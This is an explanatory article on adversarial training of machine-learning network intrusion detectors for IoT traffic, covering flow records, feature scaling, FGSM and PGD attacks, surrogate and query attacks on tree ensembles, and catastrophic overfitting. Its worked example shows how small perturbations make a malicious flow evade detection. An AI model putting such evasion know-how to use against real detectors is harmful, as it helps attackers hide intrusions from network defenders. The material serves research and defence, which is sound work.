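# Adversarial training of network intrusion detectors: does robustness to FGSM-style perturbations carry over to real IoT traffic?

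## How flow-based intrusion detectors work and what evading them means

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that monitors network traffic and flags what looks malicious. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns that analysts have written for known attacks. Many newer systems use machine learning. Developers train a classifier on past traffic labeled "benign" or "malicious", and it then labels new traffic as it arrives.

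Like image recognition models, these classifiers can misclassify adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often only slightly, to cause an error. In *SoK*, a review of 98 publications, Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) rate adversarial training as the most effective and most widespread defence. At every training step, developers generate new adversarial examples against the current model and train it to label them correctly. They usually make the examples with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or projected gradient descent (PGD), which use the model's gradients to find a small change that raises its error.

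Both procedures come from work on images, where a pixel can take any value from 0 to 255 regardless of its neighbours' values. Network traffic gives an attacker less freedom in some respects and more in others, so a detector that resists FGSM may not resist an attack that a hijacked camera could send. Whether it does depends first on what the detector takes as input.

### From packets to a flow record

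Data crosses a network in packets. Many machine-learning detectors work on summaries of flows rather than the contents of every packet, because encryption hides much of that content and reading such a large volume takes a lot of computation. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard on the subject, defines a flow as the packets that pass an observation point within some time interval and share certain properties. The usual properties are the "5-tuple": source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol.

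A router, or a dedicated probe beside it, acts as the exporter, which groups packets into flows. The exporter keeps a table of active flows, called the flow cache, and looks up each packet's five values in it. If an entry matches, the exporter adds the packet to that entry's counters; otherwise it opens a new entry. An entry becomes a finished flow record when the connection closes, when no packet has arrived for a set time (the idle timeout), or when the flow has run longer than a set maximum (the active timeout). *Flow Monitoring Explained*, by Hofstede, Čeleda and colleagues, gives typical values of 15 seconds to 5 minutes for the idle timeout and 2 to 30 minutes for the active timeout. It also puts the reduction in data at roughly 2,000 to 1.

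Their sample record keeps little information about the original traffic. It shows that one machine sent 17 packets totaling 3,329 bytes from its port 9469 to port 80 of another machine over 86.6 seconds, which is about 196 bytes per packet and roughly one packet every five seconds. It includes nothing about the packets' contents. If the sender had paused for 20 seconds halfway through, an exporter with a 15-second idle timeout would have written two records instead of one.

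Flow records depend as much on the exporter's settings as on the traffic's behaviour. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) gives the example of a 100 MB file that takes eight seconds to cross a 100 Mb/s link. An exporter that caps flows at ten seconds writes one record for the transfer, while an exporter with a one-second cap writes eight.

### Features, scaling and classifiers

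NetFlow, a format that Cisco developed in the 1990s, is the de facto standard for flow records. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets*, extracted the same 43 NetFlow features from the raw packet captures behind four public research datasets. The features include addresses, ports and protocol; bytes and packets in each direction; durations; TCP flags (control bits that open, maintain and close a connection); the shortest and longest packet; throughput; retransmissions; counts of packets in five size bands; and a few features of specific protocols such as DNS. Luay, Layeghy and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, later added ten timing features: the start and end of the flow, and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the gaps between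 packets in each direction. Many of these features depend on one another, so changing one alone can produce a record that no traffic would generate.

The raw values differ enormously in size. Byte counts can reach the millions, while gaps between packets can last microseconds. Neural networks train badly on such data, so developers first put every feature on a common scale. They often use min-max scaling, which maps each value x to (x − min) / (max − min). The result runs from 0 to 1 on the data that supplied the minimum and maximum. Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026) stress in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* that developers must take both from the training data alone, because otherwise information about the test set leaks into the model.

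Scaling also determines what counts as a "small" perturbation. Researchers limit an attack with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change it may make, measured by a chosen norm on the scaled features. With min-max scaling, a change of ε in a feature equals ε × (max − min) in real units. If the largest flow in the training data carried 1 MB, a budget of 0.05 lets the attack add or remove about 50 kB. If the training data also contains a single 10 GB backup, the same budget allows a change of about 500 MB. Without the feature ranges, readers can therefore tell very little from ε about how much the traffic has changed.

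The classifier that receives the scaled record is usually a tree ensemble or a neural network. A decision tree sorts a record through a series of threshold tests ("more than 40 packets?"). A random forest trains many trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes. XGBoost, the best-known boosting method, trains trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Pekár and colleagues judge that ensembles offer the best balance for most practical traffic classification, partly because neural networks have performed less well on tables of features than on images or text.

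The choice of model also affects the attack. FGSM and PGD need a gradient, a measure of how the model's error responds to a tiny change in each feature. Neural networks provide one, but decision trees do not, because a tiny change to a feature either crosses a threshold or has no effect. To test a random forest with FGSM, researchers therefore generate adversarial examples on a surrogate model that has usable gradients, then try them on the forest.

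### What is particular to IoT networks

The Internet of Things (IoT) covers connected devices such as cameras, thermostats, smart plugs and sensors, most of them cheap and built for one job. A smart plug tends to contact the same few servers at regular intervals with messages of similar size. Its benign flow records resemble one another far more than a laptop's do, which should make deviations easier to spot.

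The best-known threat to such devices is the botnet, a collection of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. Mirai, which became notorious in 2016, spread by scanning for cameras and home routers and trying factory-default passwords on them, then used the infected devices to flood its targets with traffic. Both activities are visible in flow records, since scanning produces many short flows to many addresses and flooding produces very large numbers of packets or near-identical flows.

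Few of these devices can run their own security software. Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025), in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, point to the devices' limited computing resources and diversity, and network operators rarely manage the devices that people connect. The natural place for a detector is the gateway, the router through which the devices reach the internet. There it can observe all traffic between the devices and the internet, but not traffic between devices that bypasses the gateway. An attacker who controls an infected camera behind the gateway can choose the size and timing of what the camera sends, but has much less influence over what it receives.

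### Evasion and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters malicious traffic, or the record of it, until a detector already in operation labels it benign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the detector learns to misclassify traffic. Adversarial training also puts altered examples into the training data, but the defender adds them, with correct labels, to protect against evasion.

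Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the detector. White-box attackers know everything, including the trained model's parameters. Grey-box attackers know part of it, such as the type of algorithm or some of the features. Black-box attackers know nothing about the detector's internals but can submit inputs and observe its outputs, which also lets them build a surrogate model. Researchers disagree about the boundary between grey-box and black-box. Vitorino and colleagues classify any method that requires knowledge of the feature set as grey-box, even if its inventors called it black-box.

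*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) replaces the white-, grey- and black-box categories with five separate attacker powers: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from the detector's verdicts, and the depth at which the attacker can make changes. An attacker can either edit a flow record directly (a feature-space attack) or alter the traffic from which the exporter computes the record (a packet-level attack). For example, lengthening a flow's duration takes only a changed number in feature space, but at packet level the attacker has to rewrite the malware so that it waits between packets.

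Their assessment of what real attackers can do casts doubt on much of the research. They think the most realistic attacker alters real traffic, can guess some of the features from general knowledge of the field, has no access to the training data, and gets no feedback because alerts go to the security staff. To gain white-box access, an attacker would have to break into one of the best-protected machines on the network, and anyone who managed that would have simpler options than subtle perturbations. Editing the flow record directly would require control of the component that computes it. Standard FGSM and PGD assume both white-box access and direct edits.

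### Measuring detection and evasion

Every measure is calculated from four counts. True positives (TP) are attacks that raised an alarm, false negatives (FN) are attacks that did not, false positives (FP) are benign flows that raised an alarm, and true negatives (TN) are benign flows that did not.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP): the share of alarms that were attacks |
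| Recall | TP / (TP + FN): the share of attacks that raised an alarm |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN): the share of benign flows that raised an alarm |
| Clean accuracy | The share of correct labels on unaltered test data |
| Robust accuracy | The share of correct labels on data that a stated attack has altered |
| Attack success rate | The share of attacked samples that end up misclassified as the attacker wants |

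Accuracy, the metric papers report most readily, is a poor guide when benign traffic dominates. Pekár and colleagues note that benign flows commonly outnumber malicious ones by 100 to 1 or even 1,000 to 1. In a million flows containing 1,000 attacks, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 950 attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms. Its accuracy is 99.0%, but its precision is below 9%. A program that labels every flow benign has an accuracy of 99.9%. If an evasion attack cut the detector's recall from 95% to 5%, its accuracy would fall only from 99.0% to 98.9%.

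A detector with high accuracy can also raise too many false alarms to be usable. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated that with 2.5 terabytes of inbound traffic a day, false alarms on 0.37% of packets would amount to about 443,000 an hour, enough to occupy nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. Counting flows instead of packets would give a much lower figure, since one flow record covers many packets, but a defence that gains robustness by raising more alarms on benign traffic can still be unusable. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, show that even a plot of recall against false positive rate can look excellent at a class ratio of 1 to 100 while precision is too low for practical use.

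IoT datasets have the opposite imbalance, with more attack traffic than benign traffic. According to Sarhan and colleagues, the original BoT-IoT dataset contains 477 benign flows among 3,668,522, so a program that flags everything would be about 99.99% accurate. They regard the attack-heavy mix in BoT-IoT and in ToN-IoT, another common IoT dataset, as unrealistic. Overall accuracy can also hide poor detection of rare attacks. On a NetFlow version of ToN-IoT, the XGBoost detector of Gurung and colleagues reached 95% accuracy on unperturbed traffic but a recall of only 0.30 on man-in-the-middle attacks, which made up 2,317 of the 3.9 million test flows.

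Robust accuracy can also fall when no attack has evaded the detector. Many experiments perturb benign flows along with malicious ones, and robust accuracy falls whenever an altered benign flow raises an alarm, which an attacker trying to avoid detection doesn't want. Some detectors also name the type of attack. If a perturbation turns "distributed denial of service" into "denial of service", robust accuracy drops even though the detector still raises an alarm. Attack success rate measures the attacker's goal more closely, but it depends on the denominator. If a detector catches 950 of 1,000 attack flows before alteration and 600 afterwards, the attack succeeds on 40% of all attack flows, or on 37% of those the detector used to catch. Erbacher found that published work has used at least three different formulas for "false alarm rate", so numbers from two papers are comparable only if both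 give their definitions.

### Four meanings of "carrying over"

A detector that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a less informed one only while the weaker attacker's records stay within the range of changes that training covered. FGSM and PGD training protects, at best, a neighbourhood of size ε around each record. A botnet operator who knows nothing about the model can pad a 17-packet flow with 500 extra packets, which may push the packet and byte counts far outside that neighbourhood while leaving the port and protocol unchanged. Whether robustness carries over therefore involves four questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

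- Does it carry over to another perturbation of the same features? Here the attacker still edits the flow record freely but uses a different method or a larger budget, for example PGD against a detector trained on FGSM.
- Does it carry over to perturbations that obey traffic rules? A constraint-respecting attack edits the record too, but keeps to the rules that real records follow, and may make large changes to the few features it can touch.
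- Does it carry over to altered packets? The attacker changes the traffic itself, and the exporter then computes every feature afresh, including those the attacker never meant to move.
- Does it carry over to another network? Different devices, different benign traffic and different exporter timeouts can all shift the records, even before anyone attacks.

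## How FGSM and PGD perturb a flow record

FGSM and PGD look for the change to a record that most increases the classifier's loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. For a malicious flow, the loss rises as the detector's probability of "malicious" falls. No scaled feature may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. FGSM changes the features by the full ε in a single step, while PGD takes many small steps and recalculates the direction of change before each one.

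### FGSM: one step of size ε

FGSM comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Its derivation replaces the loss, which may be a complicated curve, with a straight-line approximation around the record under attack. Write x for the scaled record, y for its correct label and L(x, y) for the loss of the trained model, whose parameters stay fixed during the attack. If the attacker adds δ₁ to the first feature, δ₂ to the second and so on, the new loss is approximately

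L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature rises. The attacker may set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and +ε. Since no term in the sum depends on another feature's change, the attacker can make each term as large as possible on its own. That means moving a feature up by the full ε when its gradient is positive and down by the full ε when it is negative:

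δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

∇ₓL is the list of gradients g₁, …, gₙ, one per feature. Under the linear approximation, the FGSM step raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), and no other change within the budget raises it more. A feature with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, because the budget limits each feature's change separately.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) compares the attacks that result from the usual limits on a perturbation. A limit on the largest change spreads small changes over all features, while a limit on the sum of the changes, or on the number of features changed, concentrates the attack on a few. Padding packets and leaving the rest of the traffic alone is closer to the second pattern than to FGSM's.

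The effect of FGSM grows with the number of features. If a model computes a weighted sum of n features and the weights have average magnitude m, the step moves the sum by ε × m × n, although no feature moves by more than ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested this on a logistic regression model, which turns such a sum into a probability. The model was trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on unaltered images to 99% on images altered with ε = 0.25. Those images have 784 pixels, whereas a flow record usually has under a hundred features, so each feature must move further or have a larger weight to shift the sum as much.

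### A worked flow

The following flow and detector are invented. The detector is a logistic regression model with five features and no bias term. It multiplies each scaled feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and converts s to a probability of "malicious" with 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). It raises an alarm when the probability exceeds 0.5, that is, when s is above zero. Every feature has a minimum of 0, so scaling only divides each value by the feature's range.

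| Feature | Original flow | Range | Scaled value | Weight | FGSM change at ε = 0.05 | Altered record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 s | 100 s | 0.02 | −4 | +5 s | 7 s |
| Packets | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | +6 | −50 | −40 |
| Bytes | 600 | 100,000 | 0.006 | −3 | +5,000 | 5,600 |
| Mean packet size | 60 bytes | 1,500 bytes | 0.04 | −8 | +75 bytes | 135 bytes |
| TCP flag | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −0.05 | 0.95 |

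The original score is −0.08 + 0.06 − 0.018 − 0.32 + 1 = 0.642, which gives a probability of 0.655, so the detector raises an alarm. For a malicious flow, the gradient of the loss with respect to each feature is that feature's weight times −0.345 (the probability minus one), so its sign is the opposite of the weight's. FGSM therefore increases duration, bytes and mean packet size and decreases the packet count and the flag. The weights' absolute values sum to 22, so changing each feature by 0.05 lowers the score by 0.05 × 22 = 1.1, to −0.458. The probability drops to 0.387, and the detector classifies the flow as benign.

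Moving each of five features up or down by 0.05 gives 32 combinations, and only five of these push the score below zero, so random noise of the same size would usually fail. With the right signs, any ε above about 0.029 pushes the score below zero.

FGSM is exact for this kind of model. It chooses the best direction because the loss depends on the features only through the score, which is a weighted sum of them. The straight-line approximation underestimates the rise in loss, predicting an increase from 0.42 to 0.80 when the loss actually reaches 0.95.

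The type of limit also makes a large difference in this example. FGSM moved the five scaled features by 0.25 in total. An attacker who used all 0.25 on mean packet size would raise it from 60 to 435 bytes and lower the score by 2.0, nearly twice as much as FGSM did. A test with FGSM at ε = 0.05 would never generate that record, because the change far exceeds the limit of 0.05 per feature. FGSM does generate a record with −40 packets, because its formula includes no test of whether traffic could produce the result.

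### PGD: many small steps and a correction

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated the attack as an optimisation problem and used PGD to search for the change within the budget that gives the highest loss.

1. **Start:** pick a random point where every feature is within ε of the original record.
2. **Gradient step:** calculate the gradient at the current point and move every feature by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
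3. **Projection:** if a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, set it back to the edge of the budget.
4. **Repetition:** repeat the step and the projection a fixed number of times.
5. **Restart:** run the whole procedure again from other random points and keep the record with the highest loss.

One round of PGD is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))), where xᵗ is the record after t rounds and Π is the projection. When ε limits the largest change to any feature, the projection clips each feature to within ε of its original value.

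The number of steps, their size and the starting point affect how thorough the search is. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers of IoT flows with 40 steps of size ε/4. These steps add up to ten times the budget, so each feature could cross its allowed interval several times. The researchers started from the unaltered record rather than a random point so that every run would give the same result. The search could therefore miss a stronger example elsewhere within the budget.

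PGD has no advantage over FGSM on the invented logistic detector, because the signs of the detector's gradient are the same everywhere. With ε = 0.05 and steps of ε/4, starting from the unaltered flow, the score goes from 0.642 to 0.367, 0.092, −0.183 and −0.458. The flow evades detection at the third step and reaches the same record as FGSM at the fourth. Projection keeps it there in any later steps.

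With a neural network, however, the gradient can change direction along the way. Suppose a hypothetical neural detector classifies mean packet sizes of 60 and 135 bytes as suspicious but sizes around 100 bytes as normal. At 60 bytes the gradient points upwards, so FGSM adds 75 bytes, lands on 135 and triggers an alarm. PGD moves about 19 bytes at a time. Once it passes 100 bytes, the gradient points back down, so it stays close to 100 and the flow evades detection.

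Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained adversarial examples by assuming that a network behaves linearly around an input. Many neural networks consist of linear pieces, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and that the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM often works anyway, but these results support the view that one step can be a poor guide, and a model that withstands FGSM may still fail against an attack that recalculates the gradient after each step.

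The case for PGD as a strong test rests on experiments by Mądry and colleagues. On networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that gradients could miss isolated points with much higher loss. Flow records have whole-number and yes/no features that the image experiments did not include, so a similar claim about detectors would need its own evidence.

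### What a small change meant for images

FGSM and PGD suit images because all pixels share one unit, and an attacker can change any pixel without having to change its neighbours. People can also check by eye that the altered image still shows the same thing.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tied the budget to the precision of the data. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer because of differences that small. Their best-known demonstration used ε = 0.007, equivalent to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network had converted the pixels to its own scale. They justified a much larger ε of 0.25 for handwritten digits on the grounds that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. Mądry and colleagues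 likewise chose the allowed changes to capture how similar two images look.

Changes within a budget of this kind do not alter the correct answer. If every altered picture still shows a 3, a classifier that answers "3" for all of them is correct.

A small change to a flow record may not preserve its class. Changing an attack flow's duration by 5 seconds leaves it an attack only if the traffic still does its damage. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) notes that outside images, an altered example must also obey the rules of its domain. Appearance is also a weak criterion for judging a change. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), table rows are harder to read than pictures, and an expert checking one is likely to look only at the features that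 seem important, so its measure of perceptibility gives more weight to changes in those features.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) interprets the budget differently, as the attacker's effort. That fits malware better, since longer attacks and extra traffic use more of the operator's resources. But an attacker with the resources to exceed ε has no reason to stop there, whereas someone altering a photograph risks a large change being noticed.

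### How scaling decides what ε means

In the worked flow, an ε of 0.05 corresponded to changes of 5 seconds (250% of the original value), 50 packets (500%), 5,000 bytes (833%) and 75 bytes of mean packet size (125%). In a flow that carried 80,000 bytes, the same 5,000 bytes would be a change of about 6%. The same ε can therefore allow a much larger relative change to a short scan than to a long download.

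Scaling can also make the same detector look more or less robust at the same ε. If the training data had contained one large transfer that stretched the byte range from 100,000 to 1,000,000, each scaled byte value would be ten times smaller, and the detector would need a byte weight of −30 instead of −3 to give every unaltered flow the same score. FGSM at ε = 0.05 could then add 50,000 bytes instead of 5,000. The score of the example flow would fall by 2.45 instead of 1.1, and its probability would fall to 0.141 instead of 0.387.

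Published experiments scale features differently, so the same ε can allow perturbations of different sizes. In *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT*, Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues (2021) scaled the Bot-IoT dataset's features to between −1 and 1 and applied FGSM with ε from 0 to 1. On that scale, ε = 0.1 is 5% of a feature's range, while on the usual scale from 0 to 1 it is 10%. They compared their results with an earlier study that needed only ε = 0.02 on the older NSL-KDD dataset, and suggested that Bot-IoT combined with neural networks was more robust. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the two datasets have different features and ranges.

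Raj and colleagues used z-scores, which subtract a feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Under that scaling, ε = 0.01 means one hundredth of a standard deviation, but they describe it as 1% of the feature's range. If a feature's largest value lies 50 standard deviations above its smallest, 1% of the range is half a standard deviation, which is 50 times the change they allowed.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) took the logarithm of each flow feature before standardising it, so a step of ε multiplies the raw value by a factor instead of adding a fixed amount. For the median feature, the factor was 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. Across the middle half of features, the factor at ε = 0.5 ranged from 2.4 to 13. With the median factor at ε = 0.05, the 600 bytes of the example flow would grow to about 708, compared with 5,600 under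 min-max scaling.

The budget can be set for each feature in at least two ways. Ben-Tov and colleagues multiply ε by each feature's range and scale each gradient step the same way, because ordinary PGD takes the same size step in every feature, whatever its units. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, warn that using one ε for features with very different distributions can be misleading, so they use percentiles instead. With ε at 0.05, a value at the 40th percentile of the training data may move between the 35th and the 45th. This way, a single enormous transfer has almost no effect on the budget for ordinary flows.

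Even a carefully chosen ε doesn't transfer from one experiment to the next. *TabAttackBench* (2025) increased ε for each attack, model and dataset until further increases barely improved the attack. The most common resulting value was 0.3 for both FGSM and PGD, but the best value varied so much between models and datasets that the benchmark treats direct comparisons as unsound. With the worked flow's feature ranges, an ε of 0.3 would allow changes of up to 30 seconds, 300 packets and 30,000 bytes.

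### Attacking tree ensembles without a gradient

Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, because their output is flat between thresholds and changes only at the thresholds. If the nearest threshold for mean packet size is 80 bytes, the output is the same at 60 and 79 bytes and may change at 81. The gradient at 60 bytes is zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the record unchanged.

Hard thresholds block gradient attacks on tree ensembles but do not make them robust. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the trees' thresholds as a set of constraints and used an optimisation solver to find the smallest change that flips the ensemble's decision. On handwritten digits, smaller changes were enough to fool tree ensembles than any other type of model they compared, including a neural network. Castiglione and colleagues replaced each hard threshold with a smooth curve so that gradient attacks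 work again. More smoothing gives more useful gradients but makes the smoothed model match the original less closely.

Most tests on intrusion detectors make the adversarial examples on a surrogate model, usually a neural network trained on similar data. These examples often fool the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured this on handwritten digits. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples they had made against a logistic regression model. Transfer was much weaker when the target was a neural network, which misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on the surrogate. They also showed that an attacker needs no training data of their own. They trained a surrogate on labels from 800 queries to a commercial classifier run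 by Amazon, and examples made on the surrogate fooled that classifier 96.19% of the time.

Altered flow records can also fool models they were not designed to attack. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) scaled NetFlow features to between 0 and 1, altered malicious records to attack a neural network, and also tested them on 14 other models. The median attack success rates for FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, another gradient attack, were between 0.82 and 0.88. Tree ensembles were not all affected equally. On a test set that mixed unaltered attacks with attacks altered by all eight methods in the study, recall fell from 0.97 to 0.65 for a random forest but only from 0.98 to 0.87 for LightGBM, a boosting method similar to XGBoost.

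Adversarial records can reduce the target's accuracy more than the surrogate's. In the experiment by Raj and colleagues, FGSM at ε = 0.01 left the surrogate network with about 95.5% accuracy, while the same perturbed records cut a random forest's accuracy by 73 percentage points, from 99.98%. If a forest withstands transferred examples, it may be robust, or the surrogate may have different weak points.

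Query attacks don't need a surrogate model. ZOO, by Chen (2017), estimates the gradient from how the target's confidence scores change as the attacker varies the input. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), estimates the gradient's direction using only the target's final labels. Both require the attacker to query the detector repeatedly and see its output, which real attackers can seldom do.

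## How perturbed examples are added to training

In adversarial training, developers train a detector on flows that FGSM or PGD has perturbed against its current version. Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal in one formula:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the detector's parameters, E is the average over flows, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as every δ that moves no scaled feature by more than ε. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the altered version of each flow that has the highest loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on those altered versions instead of the originals.

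If the inner loss were close to zero for a flow, no attack within S could make the detector misclassify it. That guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, such as padding a flow with 500 packets when ε allows only 50. FGSM and PGD only approximate the maximum, so a detector can have a low loss on the examples they find but a high loss on others in S.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out the training loop step by step:

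1. **Attack:** take a batch of flows, hold the detector's parameters fixed, and run FGSM or PGD on each flow.
2. **Update:** hold the altered flows fixed and change the parameters to lower the loss on them.
3. **Repeat:** move to the next batch and generate new examples against the updated detector.

Some developers train on a mix of altered and unaltered flows. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the two kinds of example equally in the loss, while Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered examples.

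### Training, retraining and fine-tuning

Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish three methods that papers often group under one name. One of them, adversarial training, follows the loop above. Because the examples change whenever the detector does, the developer can expect the detector to resist any attack within the budget, provided the inner attack is thorough enough.

In adversarial retraining, the developer attacks a finished detector once, adds the resulting examples to the original data, and trains again. The new detector should recognise those examples and records close to them. But retraining changes the decision boundary, and the developer has generated no examples against the new one, so an attacker who targets the retrained detector may find new ways to evade it. Retraining works with any classifier, and it can use slow attacks because it runs them only once. Dyrmishi and colleagues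 needed 0.95 seconds per example with FENCE, a constraint-respecting attack on botnet detectors, and 0.12 with PGD. With FENCE, one batch of 100,000 examples takes about 26 hours, and generating a new batch in each of 100 training epochs (passes through the data) would take about 110 days.

Adversarial fine-tuning starts with ordinary training and then switches to adversarial examples alone for the last few epochs. It takes less computation than full adversarial training because the attack runs only in those epochs. The examples are still generated during training, but the detector has less time to stop relying on the features it learned first.

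### What adversarial training changes in a detector

Logistic regression shows the effect exactly, because FGSM finds the worst change for such a model. Set y to +1 for malicious flows and −1 for benign ones. The margin m is y times the detector's score, so it is positive when the detector is right, and the ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). An attacker who may move every feature by ε can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed, the worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss with a smaller margin:

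log(1 + exp(−(m − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|))))

In the worked example, FGSM at ε = 0.05 raises the flow's loss from 0.42 to 0.95. Adversarial training minimises the higher loss, so it penalises every unit of weight. A weight is worth keeping only if it adds more to the margin than an attacker can take away.

The attacker can push malicious flows down by ε on a feature and benign flows up by ε, which closes any gap of up to 2ε between them. Training therefore drives a feature's weight towards zero unless the feature separates the two classes by more than about 2ε on average, with harder-to-classify flows counting for more. With the ranges in the worked example and ε = 0.05, the gap must exceed about 100 packets or 10 seconds. If scanning flows average 10 packets and comparable benign flows average 60, an ordinary detector can use the difference, but an adversarially trained linear detector will give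 it little weight. Min-max scaling makes this problem common because a few huge transfers squeeze most flows into a narrow band near zero.

Many weak features can still add up to an accurate detector, so giving them up lowers accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) shows this with a toy dataset, also described in *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), in which one strong feature matches the label 90% of the time and many weak features are each only slightly correlated with it. If there are 100 weak features, each averaging +0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1, their average gives the right answer about 98% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.4 can shift every weak feature to the other class's average, which cuts that accuracy to about 2%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.4 can't reverse its sign, and a robust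 model that relies on it is limited to 90% accuracy.

In the worked example, the TCP flag, which is either 0 or 1, separates most clearly on the scaled range. A detector with a weight of 0.642 on the flag and no other weights would give the example flow the same score as before, and FGSM at ε = 0.05 would lower that score by only 0.032. This detector would also raise an alarm on every benign flow with the flag set. An attacker who can send the traffic without the flag changes the feature by 1, which is twenty times ε, and reduces the score to zero. Adversarial training can therefore shift a detector's reliance onto features that look stable under a small ε but are easy to change in real traffic.

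The penalty resembles L1 regularisation, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training instead subtracts the penalty from the margin, so it fades once the model classifies the data confidently. If the model cannot fit the data well, the penalty makes the fit worse.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM tests a neural network at only one point in the allowed set, so the network may learn to classify that point correctly without becoming robust around it. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using FGSM steps as large as the full perturbation budget. It classified 85% of unaltered images correctly but none of the images that PGD had altered.

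Plain FGSM raises or lowers each feature by exactly ε, or leaves it unchanged if the gradient is zero, so the model never trains on intermediate values. This could produce the hypothetical detector that accepted only mean packet sizes around 100 bytes, because every example FGSM generates from a 60-byte flow would have a mean packet size of 135 bytes.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training data. When it happens, accuracy against FGSM suddenly rises while accuracy against PGD falls. It also occurred in training with single-step DeepFool, so it isn't specific to FGSM.

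Wong and colleagues remedied the collapse with little extra computation by starting the FGSM step from a random point within the budget. Accuracy against PGD rose from 0% to 44%, and to 46% with a slightly larger step, but doubling the step size brought the collapse back. They could also stop training when accuracy against PGD on a small batch dropped, though this left the network with only 71% clean accuracy and 39% against PGD.

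The random start was less dependable in later experiments. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same network with more than 20 fast methods. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, FGSM with a random start averaged 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of more than five points across three runs. Other single-step methods varied far less between runs. The best of them reached 50.1%, compared with 50.5% for the strongest version of PGD training, and took 42% as long.

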